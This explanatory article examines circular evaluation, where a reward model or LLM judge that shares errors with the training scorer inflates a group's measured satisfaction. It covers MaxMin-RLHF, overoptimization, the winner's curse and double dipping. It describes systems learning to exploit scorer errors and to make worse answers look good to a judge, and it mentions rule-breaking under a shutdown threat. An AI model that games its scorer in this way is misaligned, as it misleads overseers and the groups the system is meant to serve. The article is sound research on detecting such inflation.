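# Circularity when reward models or LLM judges score how well an AI system satisfies different groups

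## Group satisfaction, and how a model comes to score it

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn part of their behaviour from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. These judgements differ partly along group lines such as age, gender or ethnicity. Some researchers try to train models to do better for whichever group they serve worst. Such a method works if members of that group like the new system's answers more than the old one's, but researchers often use another model to score the answers instead of asking those people. If that model makes the same mistakes as the one that guided the training, the evaluation is circular, and the group's score can rise more than its members' opinion of the system.

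### From preferences to scores

The raw material is preference data. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and a dataset collects thousands of such choices. A *reward model* condenses them into a function that gives any response a number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual recipe: take a language model, attach a small output layer that returns a single score, and adjust the whole until the scores account for the recorded choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

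P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead predicts that the higher-scoring response is chosen 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Fitting the reward model means minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the dataset.

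The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change any prediction. A score of 3 from one group's reward model therefore may not represent the same satisfaction as a 3 from another's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) met the same problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models, because the minimum of the models' scores is meaningless until the constants are fixed. They added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Another solution is to report win rates, the share of comparisons in which a system beats a common baseline.

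An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that a researcher gives instructions, a question and two answers, and asks for a verdict. It needs no preference labels of its own. The instructions in an influential early prompt, which Lambert reprints, are to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' length and order. Developers also use judges to produce preference data from large numbers of response pairs, then train reward models on that data. Reward models and LLM judges are both *scorers* when they are used in place of a group's own ratings.

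Once a scorer exists, developers train the language model to please it. The model writes responses, the scorer rates them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart: it is the average, over responses that π writes, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. A cheaper method, best-of-n, leaves the model alone, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. In either case the scorer that did the steering is the *training scorer*.

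The penalty exists because the score is only a proxy for quality. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising after real quality has levelled off or begun to fall, which researchers call *overoptimization*. Typical symptoms are wordy, confident answers that help nobody. A KL penalty limits how far training can move the model toward exploiting the scorer's mistakes, but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, it does not correct them.

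### The mean and the minimum

*Group satisfaction* is the average rating, or the win rate, that members of a group would themselves give a system's outputs. An ordinary reward model does not estimate this for any particular group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) define a group's preference as the share of its members who favour one response over another. They show that a reward model fitted to everyone's choices at once learns the average of these shares, weighted by how much of the data comes from each group. They tested the effect on two groups of simulated users with different tastes. When the groups were equally represented in the data, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected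 from guessing.

The obvious remedy is to train a separate reward model for each group, but this depends on drawing the groups well. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very fine groups may leave too little data to train on.

A developer who has scores for each group still has to decide how to use them. Suppose group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%, and both groups rate two systems out of ten.

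| | Group A (80%) | Group B (20%) | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| System 2 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

A utilitarian objective maximizes the mean, so it favors System 1. An egalitarian objective maximizes the minimum, or *worst-group score*, so it favors System 2, even though System 2 scores 1.5 points lower for four users in five. Chakraborty and colleagues turn the egalitarian rule, which comes from social choice theory, into a training loop. In each round, the algorithm computes every group's current score and updates the language model towards the reward model of the lowest-scoring group, with the usual KL penalty.

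Which of the two objectives is fairer is a moral question, but measurement error affects them differently. If a scorer overestimates group B's satisfaction with System 1 by one point, the mean rises by 0.2 and the minimum rises by one. The egalitarian objective therefore depends most on the score of one group, often the group with the least data.

### Why a model does the scoring

Asking people is expensive. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A modest test with five groups, 200 prompts per group and three raters per prompt needs 3,000 ratings, which would cost roughly $3,000 to $30,000 from people and under $30 from a model. The human figure also assumes that raters are easy to find. If a group makes up 2% of a survey panel, recruiters have to screen about fifty people for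 each member they enrol.

Researchers also can't reuse the ratings on the next system. Each rating applies to a particular response, and changing the training method, or even just β, produces a system whose responses nobody has rated. Reinforcement learning uses scores far faster than people could supply them, so most projects have already built or rented a scorer before evaluation begins, and using it again for evaluation costs almost nothing.

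### Four degrees of overlap

An evaluation is *circular* when its scorer shares errors with the training scorer, so it counts exploiting those errors as success. How many errors two scorers share depends on what else they have in common. The usual cases fall into four arrangements, ordered from most overlap to least. The order is a rule of thumb, and how much scores are inflated also depends on how strongly training optimized for the training scorer's scores.

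The evaluation may reuse the scorer that the system was trained on. Every scorer error that the system learned to exploit will then still raise its score. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) compares this to testing BM25, an old keyword-matching formula for search engines, by declaring the ten documents it ranks highest to be the relevant ones. Nobody would accept that test, because BM25 is certain to get perfect precision.

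Training a new scorer on the same labels removes errors specific to one training run, but the faults in the labels remain. If a small group's annotators happened to favour confident answers in a few dozen comparisons, both reward models will learn that the group likes confidence. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their systems with a larger reward model built from the same data, warned that its errors might be correlated with those of the smaller ones, and added judgements from PaLM 2, a Google model that had no access to those data. They also found that reward models trained on the same labels score responses more alike when they share a pretrained model. They pretrained several copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, built reward models on each copy from the same preference data, and used one reward model to choose the best of n responses. That reward model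 gave the chosen responses the highest scores. Reward models built on the same pretrained copy gave them lower scores, and those built on other copies gave them markedly lower scores still.

Evaluation can be circular even with new labels if the same model produces them. If one AI model simulates a group's members to produce the training labels, and simulates them again to judge the finished system, any error in how it represents the group affects both training and evaluation. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, for instance, GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar case, in which one model writes the training responses and a related model judges the result. The judge could be the same model, a descendant or ancestor of it, or another member of its family, and favouritism increased with the closeness of the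 relation. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating machine-written reports, notes that such overlap can arise unintentionally from a shared underlying model or a similar prompt. The framework used a model from a different family and tied the evaluation to source documents, a combination that resisted circularity in its tests.

Judges from different model families can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three verdicts carried about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Judges from different companies shared errors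 about as much as judges from a single company did. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the shared errors, since adjusting for it left the correlation almost unchanged on the main benchmark.

Similar pretraining is a plausible cause, but Hossain and colleagues did not isolate it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and lists shared training priors as one of several explanations that its data cannot separate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that shared errors inflate scores because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer. Judges in that study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own provider. All these benchmarks have one reference answer per question,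 so they do not show whether judges also share errors about what a particular group wants.

### Circular and merely inaccurate

A scorer can be inaccurate without being circular. Small open-weight judges in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues picked the better response only about two times in three, but their errors had almost no correlation with those of the leading models (0.07). A system that had learned to exploit a leading model would gain little from such a judge, and a real improvement would still show with enough comparisons. A judge that is right 92% of the time, however, can mislead badly if the system has learned to produce the other 8%. Dietz and colleagues tested UMBRELA, an LLM judge of search results, before and after systems used its grades. It first ranked 60 search systems from a 2024 evaluation campaign much as human assessors did, disagreeing about which system was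 better in 8% of pairs. When the researchers re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's own grades, the disagreement rose to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones. Some of the added disagreement may have arisen because re-sorting makes systems more alike and therefore harder to order. UMBRELA itself was no less accurate than before, but the systems were now using its grades. The human scores also rose after the re-sorting, so the systems had improved, which shows that a circular evaluation can exaggerate a real gain as well as invent one.

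### Two meanings of "held-out"

*Held-out human ratings* are ratings of the final system's outputs by group members whose data trained neither the system nor the scorer, so they avoid all four kinds of overlap. Human raters are inconsistent, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats their annotation as unreliable enough to justify testing judges without it, for instance by checking whether a verdict flips when the two answers swap places. But a perfectly consistent judge can still share all the training scorer's errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-generated preferences are biased but have little noise. Adding raters averages out noise, but adding verdicts from a biased judge doesn't remove its bias. Group satisfaction is also defined by what members say, so their ratings sample it directly. Few studies,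 however, have a worst-group method's outputs rated by both its own scorer and held-out group members.

A test on *held-out preference pairs* is far more common. Researchers set aside part of a preference dataset and check whether the scorer predicts the choices in it. For example, Halpern and colleagues train small sets of reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it, and they measure the match on held-out prompts. This is a fair test of a claim about reward models, but it doesn't show what the annotators would think of a system trained on those models, because their recorded choices were about responses that already existed.

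Reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons can still disagree about new responses. Eisenstein and colleagues tested 25 reward models at the largest size they trained in bulk. The models predicted held-out choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the differences between their scores, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Dietz and colleagues describe the same weakness in search evaluation, where researchers validate a judge on older systems and then use it to rank newer ones that work differently.

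## Why, in theory, the worst-off group's score rises more than its satisfaction

A scorer that is right on average can still overrate the responses it is used to select. Suppose a reward model rates sixteen responses, some too high and some too low, so that its errors cancel out. The response with the highest score is probably better than most, but its score is probably also too high, because being overrated helps a response win just as real quality does. Larger errors inflate the winning score more, and errors are likely to be larger for a small or unusual group.

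### The parts of a score

Take the score that a scorer gives a response on behalf of one group, and split it into three parts:

S = U + b + v

U is the satisfaction that the group's members would report themselves. The term b is error that all similar scorers share, for instance because they were built from the same pretrained model or because every annotator followed the same flawed instructions. The term v is error specific to one scorer, which comes from the particular sample of people and comparisons in its training data. Whether an error counts as b or v depends on which scorers one compares. A chance error in one reward model's training labels is part of b if the second model is trained on the same labels, but part of v if the second model is trained on newly collected ones.

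All three terms describe how a response differs from the average candidate for its prompt. An error that raises every candidate's score equally does not affect which one wins, so a search for high scores can exploit only errors that vary between responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates out constant offsets for this reason.

Now let a developer draw n candidates and return the one with the highest S. If the terms follow normal distributions, the winner's expected score is c·s above the average candidate's, where s is the standard deviation of S and c is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Any other measure M of the winning response, such as its true satisfaction or its score from a second scorer, rises in proportion. The proportion is the slope of the line that best predicts M from S, which is Cov(M, S)/s². Therefore

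expected gain in M = [Cov(M, S)/s²] · c·s = Cov(M, S) · c/s

Animal breeders call a version of this the breeder's equation. If a farmer breeds only the heaviest cattle, the offspring are heavier than average but lighter than their parents, because part of the parents' weight came from good feed and luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the equation to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test.

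### Sixteen candidates, two groups

Let U have a variance of 1 in both groups, and let the three terms be independent. The training scorer's covariance with itself is then its variance, 1 + Var(b) + Var(v). A fresh scorer, built the same way from a new sample of labels, has the same b but a new v, so its covariance with the training scorer is 1 + Var(b). True satisfaction shares only U with the training scorer, so their covariance is 1.

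For a minority group, set Var(b) = 1 and Var(v) = 2, so that s is 2. For a majority group, set Var(b) = 0.1 and Var(v) = 0.2, so that s is about 1.14. With sixteen candidates c is about 1.77. A developer who picks the best of sixteen for each group separately can expect these gains:

| Gain according to | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Training scorer | 3.53 | 2.01 |
| Fresh scorer, new labels | 1.77 | 1.70 |
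| The group's own satisfaction | 0.88 | 1.55 |

The training scorer shows the largest gain for the group whose satisfaction rises least. Suppose the minority began one point behind the majority. By the training scorer's measure, it is now half a point ahead, and the worst-group score has risen by 3.01. By the fresh scorer's measure, the minority is still about 0.9 points behind. The true gap has widened from 1 point to 1.67, and the worst-off group's satisfaction has risen by 0.88.

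Drawing more candidates increases c, which multiplies every number in the table by the same factor. Whether the developer draws four candidates or four thousand, a quarter of the minority's measured gain is real, compared with 77% of the majority's. An inaccurate scorer that shares none of the training scorer's errors, and so is not circular, would measure an average gain of 0.88 for the minority.

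The variances are illustrative, but there are reasons to expect them to differ in this direction. Sampling variance, Var(v), is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so it would be about ten times larger for the minority if that group had supplied a tenth as many. The minority's shared error may also be larger, since *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that most of the open-weight judges it tested matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones.

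### How much the assumptions matter

With normal distributions, satisfaction always rises when the score does, but more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same proportion for a proxy with independent noise, but notes that its experiments contradict it, because overoptimization eventually lowers the true reward. Either the errors have a different distribution or another mechanism causes the decline.

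The gap could depend on how common extreme errors are in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies how a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. The effect is weak if the error is normally distributed, but if extreme errors are much more common, as in a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the way the error depends on the true value also matters. In one of its cases, the true value falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, the reverse of what one might expect.

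Assuming normal curves works fairly well in at least one practical setting. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models write four revisions of an instruction at a time, chose the revision that did best on a small set of questions, and tested it on other questions. They then measured the fraction of its original advantage over the average revision that remained. Across nine settings, the normal model's prediction differed from the observed fraction by 0.064 on average, and it was too high where a few revisions had done very badly. With sixteen questions, the fraction that remained ranged from 1% to 51%. Because the questions had known right answers, the experiment tests the part of the theory about v, not the part about b.

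The assumption that U and b are independent is probably the least realistic one for a minority. When a scorer that learned mostly from the majority estimates the minority's satisfaction, it will tend to overrate responses that the majority likes and the minority doesn't. The shared error is then negatively correlated with the minority's satisfaction. If their covariance is −0.5 and the variances are unchanged, the gain is 3.06 on the training scorer and 1.02 on a fresh scorer. The true gain is 0.51, a sixth of the gain on the training scorer.

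The example also picks a separate winner for each group, which a system that gives everyone the same answer can't do. But if the minority starts so far behind that its score is always the lowest, a rule that maximizes the minimum score selects by the minority's score alone, so the minority's column in the table still holds. The majority's result depends on how similar the two groups' tastes are. If their satisfaction has a correlation of 0.5 and the minority scorer's errors are unrelated to the majority's tastes, the majority gains 0.44, but it loses if the two groups' tastes are opposed.

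### Shared error survives averaging and fresh data

Averaging several scorers solves part of the problem. An average of J scorers has the same b as each of them, but the variance of v falls to Var(v)/J. With five scorers, the minority's Var(v) drops from 2 to 0.4, the measured gain drops to 2.74, and the true gain rises from 0.88 to 1.14. With unlimited scorers, or unlimited labels for a single one, v disappears. The training scorer and a fresh scorer then both show a gain of 2.50, twice the true gain of 1.25, so agreement between them is not evidence that either is right.

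Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal this error. Adding any quantity that varies between responses to the true satisfaction, and subtracting it from every scorer's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores are therefore consistent with the group being satisfied or dissatisfied. Disagreement between scorers gives information only about v, so finding b requires an outside measure such as human ratings. Noise in that measure looks the same as an error shared by all the scorers, which Afrin and Shihab address by using two outside measures whose errors are independent. Two separately recruited panels of group members might meet that condition.

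Shared error also defeats the common practice of training one model to make decisions and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two relied on a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions. Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. A published algorithm and evaluation method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% estimated in studies of real refugees.

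Their theoretical examples are more worrying for reward models. The false gain can be arbitrarily large even if the evaluating model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, belongs to a model family that contains the truth, and was trained on a separate sample. One cause is regularization, which pulls a model's estimates towards a default where data are scarce. It pulls two models the same way even if they are trained on separate data, so the resulting error belongs to b. Data will usually be scarce on how a small group reacts to the unusual responses that optimization tends to produce. None of this proves that a reported gain is false. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers, one team estimated its gains without a predictive model and found real gains.

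### When the training scorer can judge its own selections

The optimizer's curse is decision analysts' term for the gap between a chosen option's estimated value and its actual value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

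The proposed Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with a prior expectation, moving unreliable estimates further towards the prior. In the two-group example, the minority's scores are divided by 4 and the majority's by 1.3. The training scorer's gains of 3.53 for the minority and 2.01 for the majority become 0.88 and 1.55, which are the true values. The corrected scorer is calibrated, meaning that responses with a score of 2 have an average satisfaction of 2. This remains true when the highest-scoring responses are selected, so a calibrated training scorer can evaluate its own selections without inflation, even though the same scorer is used for both steps.

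However, the calibration must hold for the selected responses. Suppose someone calibrates the fresh scorer on ordinary candidates, which again means dividing the minority's scores by 4. On the responses that the training scorer selected, the fresh scorer will then show a gain of 0.44, half the true gain. The right divisor for those responses is 2, because the selection exploited the training scorer's v but not the fresh scorer's. Reinforcement learning changes the responses themselves, so both divisors may then be wrong.

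Dividing every score in a group by the same number preserves the ranking within that group but changes comparisons between groups. If the minority began a point behind, its corrected score would still be the lowest after selection, so a method that targets the lowest-scoring group would keep targeting it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, correction improved the measurements more than the systems. Shrinking the winners' advantages brought their average from 5.0 points away from the held-out result to within 0.6 points, but a Bayesian rule for accepting revisions did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored highest.

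Correcting scores this way requires knowing Var(b), which takes ratings from group members. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers a more cautious alternative for data that record which group made each comparison. It estimates a range of plausible reward functions for each group and optimizes the egalitarian objective using pessimistic values from those ranges. A group with few comparisons gets a wide range, which guards against v. The guarantee assumes that a linear model can represent the group's true rewards, so it offers no protection if the scorers are wrong because that assumption is false.

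### A noisy judge that nobody optimized against

A judge's errors can also make a method look worse than it is. Let θ be the share of comparisons in which a group's members really prefer the new system. Let q₁ be the judge's chance of agreeing when they prefer the new system, and q₀ its chance of agreeing when they prefer the old one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the win rate that the judge will report on average:

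(q₀ + q₁ − 1) · θ + (1 − q₀)

If the judge agrees with the members 72.5% of the time, whichever response they prefer, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.275 = 54.5%. At 60% agreement, it is measured as 52%. Random errors cancel out in an average of scores, but a wrong verdict always counts for the other side, which pulls the win rate towards one half. A real improvement may therefore be hard to detect for a group whose preferences the judge predicts badly.

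Unequal error rates can reverse the effect. In an example from Lee and colleagues, q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 0.9, and the judge overstates every true rate below 75%, scoring 60% as 66%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports a real case in which GPT-4o-mini consistently overestimated the win rate of Claude 4 Opus.

Researchers who know q₀ and q₁ can solve the formula for θ. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. But at 72.5% agreement, the correction divides by 0.45, which more than doubles the sampling error, and *Efficient Inference* found the resulting intervals too wide to be informative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies conditions in which corrected scores are systematically biased or even rank two models in the wrong order.

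The correction can give a badly wrong estimate if the system has learned to exploit the judge. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of responses changes, provided q₀ and q₁ stay the same. Suppose training teaches the system to make its worse answers look good, and q₀ falls from 0.725 to 0.5. If the true win rate is 60%, the judge's scores will put it at 63.5%, and correcting that figure with the old values of q₀ and q₁ will give 80%.

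### The lowest of several averages

The worst-group score, which *APPA* (2026) reports for a method of aligning one model with several groups, is biased downward even with human ratings. Each group's average contains sampling noise, and the lowest average usually belongs to a group whose noise is negative. If five groups are equally satisfied and each average has a standard error of 0.2 points, the lowest will be 0.23 points too low in expectation, and with ten groups it will be 0.31 points too low. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes the corresponding upward bias for winners, such as the demographic group that seems to benefit most from a treatment.

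The bias can make a method that equalizes the groups look less effective than it is. When one group is far behind the others, it almost always scores lowest despite the noise, so the measured minimum is close to correct. If a new system then brings all five groups level, any of them can score lowest by chance, and the measured minimum will be about 0.23 points too low.

Following one group over time produces an error in the other direction. Suppose researchers use a first round of ratings to find the worst-off group and then collect a second round from that group alone. They picked it partly because bad luck lowered its first score, and that luck probably won't repeat. If the five groups were really equal, its average should rise by 0.23 points with no change to the system, an effect called regression to the mean. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a case where researchers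 sort neurons by their baseline activity and then find that the quiet ones have become more active. Comparing the new system with second-round ratings of the old one removes the error, since the old system's score will rise too.

An automatic scorer that rates the same responses twice will make the same errors both times, so there is no rebound. The rebound appears when a different scorer or a panel of people does the second rating.

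### Groups that the reward models define

Everything so far assumes that researchers know who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm in MaxMin-RLHF works without this information. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that gives the highest probability to that user's recorded choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The final reward models are also used to sort the test users into groups.

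If a group is defined as the people whose choices a reward model fits well, training and evaluation overlap in another way. For example, two useless reward models might each match any given choice with probability one half, independently of each other. If a user with ten recorded choices is assigned to whichever model matches more of them, that model will match 59% of those choices on average, but only 50% of the user's next ten.

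Clustering can also create groups where none exist. If people's tastes follow a single bell curve and an algorithm cuts it in the middle, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary significance tests, which assume someone fixed the groups before seeing the data. Defining the groups on one data set and comparing them on another doesn't solve the problem. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) found in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that false positives remain far too common, because a researcher still has to assign people in the second data set to groups, usually from the values that the test will compare.

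*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) notes that assigning each user to exactly one cluster can cause overfitting when a cluster has few members. Its method instead lets every user contribute a little to every cluster's reward model.

Chakraborty and colleagues could check their groups because they had simulated the users and knew where each one belonged. After four rounds, the algorithm had placed every user correctly. With real people, there may be no correct grouping to check against, and human ratings don't entirely fix this. Suppose a reward model wrongly implies that a group likes confident answers. If it also assigns new raters to groups, it will tend to select people who do like them, and they will truthfully report being satisfied. The people the developer meant to help may be in another cluster. Recording membership separately, for instance through survey questions,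 prevents the reward model from affecting which raters represent the group.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain researchers argued about the same kind of error in 2009. A functional MRI scanner measures activity in up to about 100,000 small volumes of brain, called voxels. Researchers often select voxels that respond to something and then measure how strongly those voxels respond. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define "double dipping" as using the same data for both steps when the result isn't independent of the selection. They examined 134 functional MRI papers from five leading journals and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell.

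In their most striking demonstration, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to choose voxels that distinguished between conditions, then trained a classifier on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels using data independent of the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so part of the original finding was genuine.

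A developer who tests a system on new prompts but keeps the training scorer makes a similar mistake, because the scorer still has the same errors. This is harder to fix than the problem in neuroscience, where new scans bring new noise, because new labels collected in the same way can reproduce b in full.

Language model researchers have begun to guard against circular analysis in other areas. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how often models break rules. Models do this so rarely that evaluators may revise a scenario until it happens. Suppose the final scenario includes a threat to shut the model down. Because the evaluators tuned the scenario with the threat in place, removing it will probably reduce the rule-breaking even if the threat didn't cause it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their revisions on randomly chosen versions of each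 scenario and randomly chosen models.

The damage from circularity varies by case. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) brought together five researchers with differing views. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, and that slight distortions are common while severe ones are less so. Lindquist added that the bias may be small when the effect is large or the noise is low, as is the case for the majority in the two-group example. The five also agreed that a conclusion about a population requires independent subjects. For group satisfaction, that means using held-out raters rather than the original annotators, whose tastes shaped the scorer.

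## Controlled experiments where the true score or the judge's origin is known

The error sizes in the two-group example were invented. To measure real errors, researchers need to know how good each response is. Some use a large reward model in place of people and treat its scores as the truth, so they can measure exactly how far any other scorer's results differ from them. Others don't know the true score but control which model supplies the training data and which one judges the result.

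### A model in place of people

The first approach comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by three OpenAI researchers. Their *gold reward model*, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), scored pairs of responses from a smaller language model and labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

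The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, the gold score's gain is approximately

d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after experiments with up to 1,000 candidates (a divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results for 60,000 candidates (a divergence of about 10).

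Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More comparisons also raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

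The researchers attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

One of their examples also shows the weakness of the design, which measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from people. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's highest-scoring response out of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a response about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a response about potholes that damage passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would disagree that the pothole answer is better than "A sponge", but the experiment treats the gold model's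 scores as correct by definition.

Simulated annotators may also be too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, flipped some of the simulated choices at random. Of the rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced overoptimization. This noise had a larger effect than variety among the simulated annotators. If the simulated members of a group never contradict themselves, the simulation could therefore fail to reproduce overoptimization that real members' labels would cause.

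### How much optimization the labels support

The OpenAI researchers found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. The attainable gold gain then grows roughly as

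√min(log M, K)

The derivation treats optimization as choosing from a pool of responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected reward of the best of m responses is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A divergence budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K responses, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data set a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however the developer uses the comparisons. The lower of the two limits applies, so K should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

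Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They varied the number of candidates in best-of-n and recorded the highest gold gain each proxy achieved. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

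The formula still accounted for about 95% to 96% of the variation when the researchers made the labels noisy by drawing them at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. But log M without the square root fitted nearly as well in most settings, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They didn't train a language model against the proxies or use human preferences.

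### One budget for two groups

Aouad and colleagues don't study groups in their theory or experiments, but their formula suggests what happens when one group supplies much less data. Suppose a minority supplies 1,000 comparisons and a majority 100,000, and each group has its own reward model. If we ignore the overlap between prompts by setting p to 1, the minority's data support 60% of the majority's divergence budget (the ratio of the logarithms, 6.9 to 11.5) and about 77% of its gain (the square root of that ratio). If only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the figures fall to 33% and 58%.

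A developer who trains one system for everyone may set a single optimization budget, probably one that suits the majority. At a divergence of 11.5, the system will have moved well past what the minority's data support. The best-of-n curve from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the minority's gold score peaks at a divergence of 6.9, it will have lost 8% of its peak gain by 11.5. Over the same range, the proxy score will have risen by another 29%, because it grows approximately in proportion to the square root of the divergence. An evaluation that reused the minority's reward model would report the increase in the proxy score.

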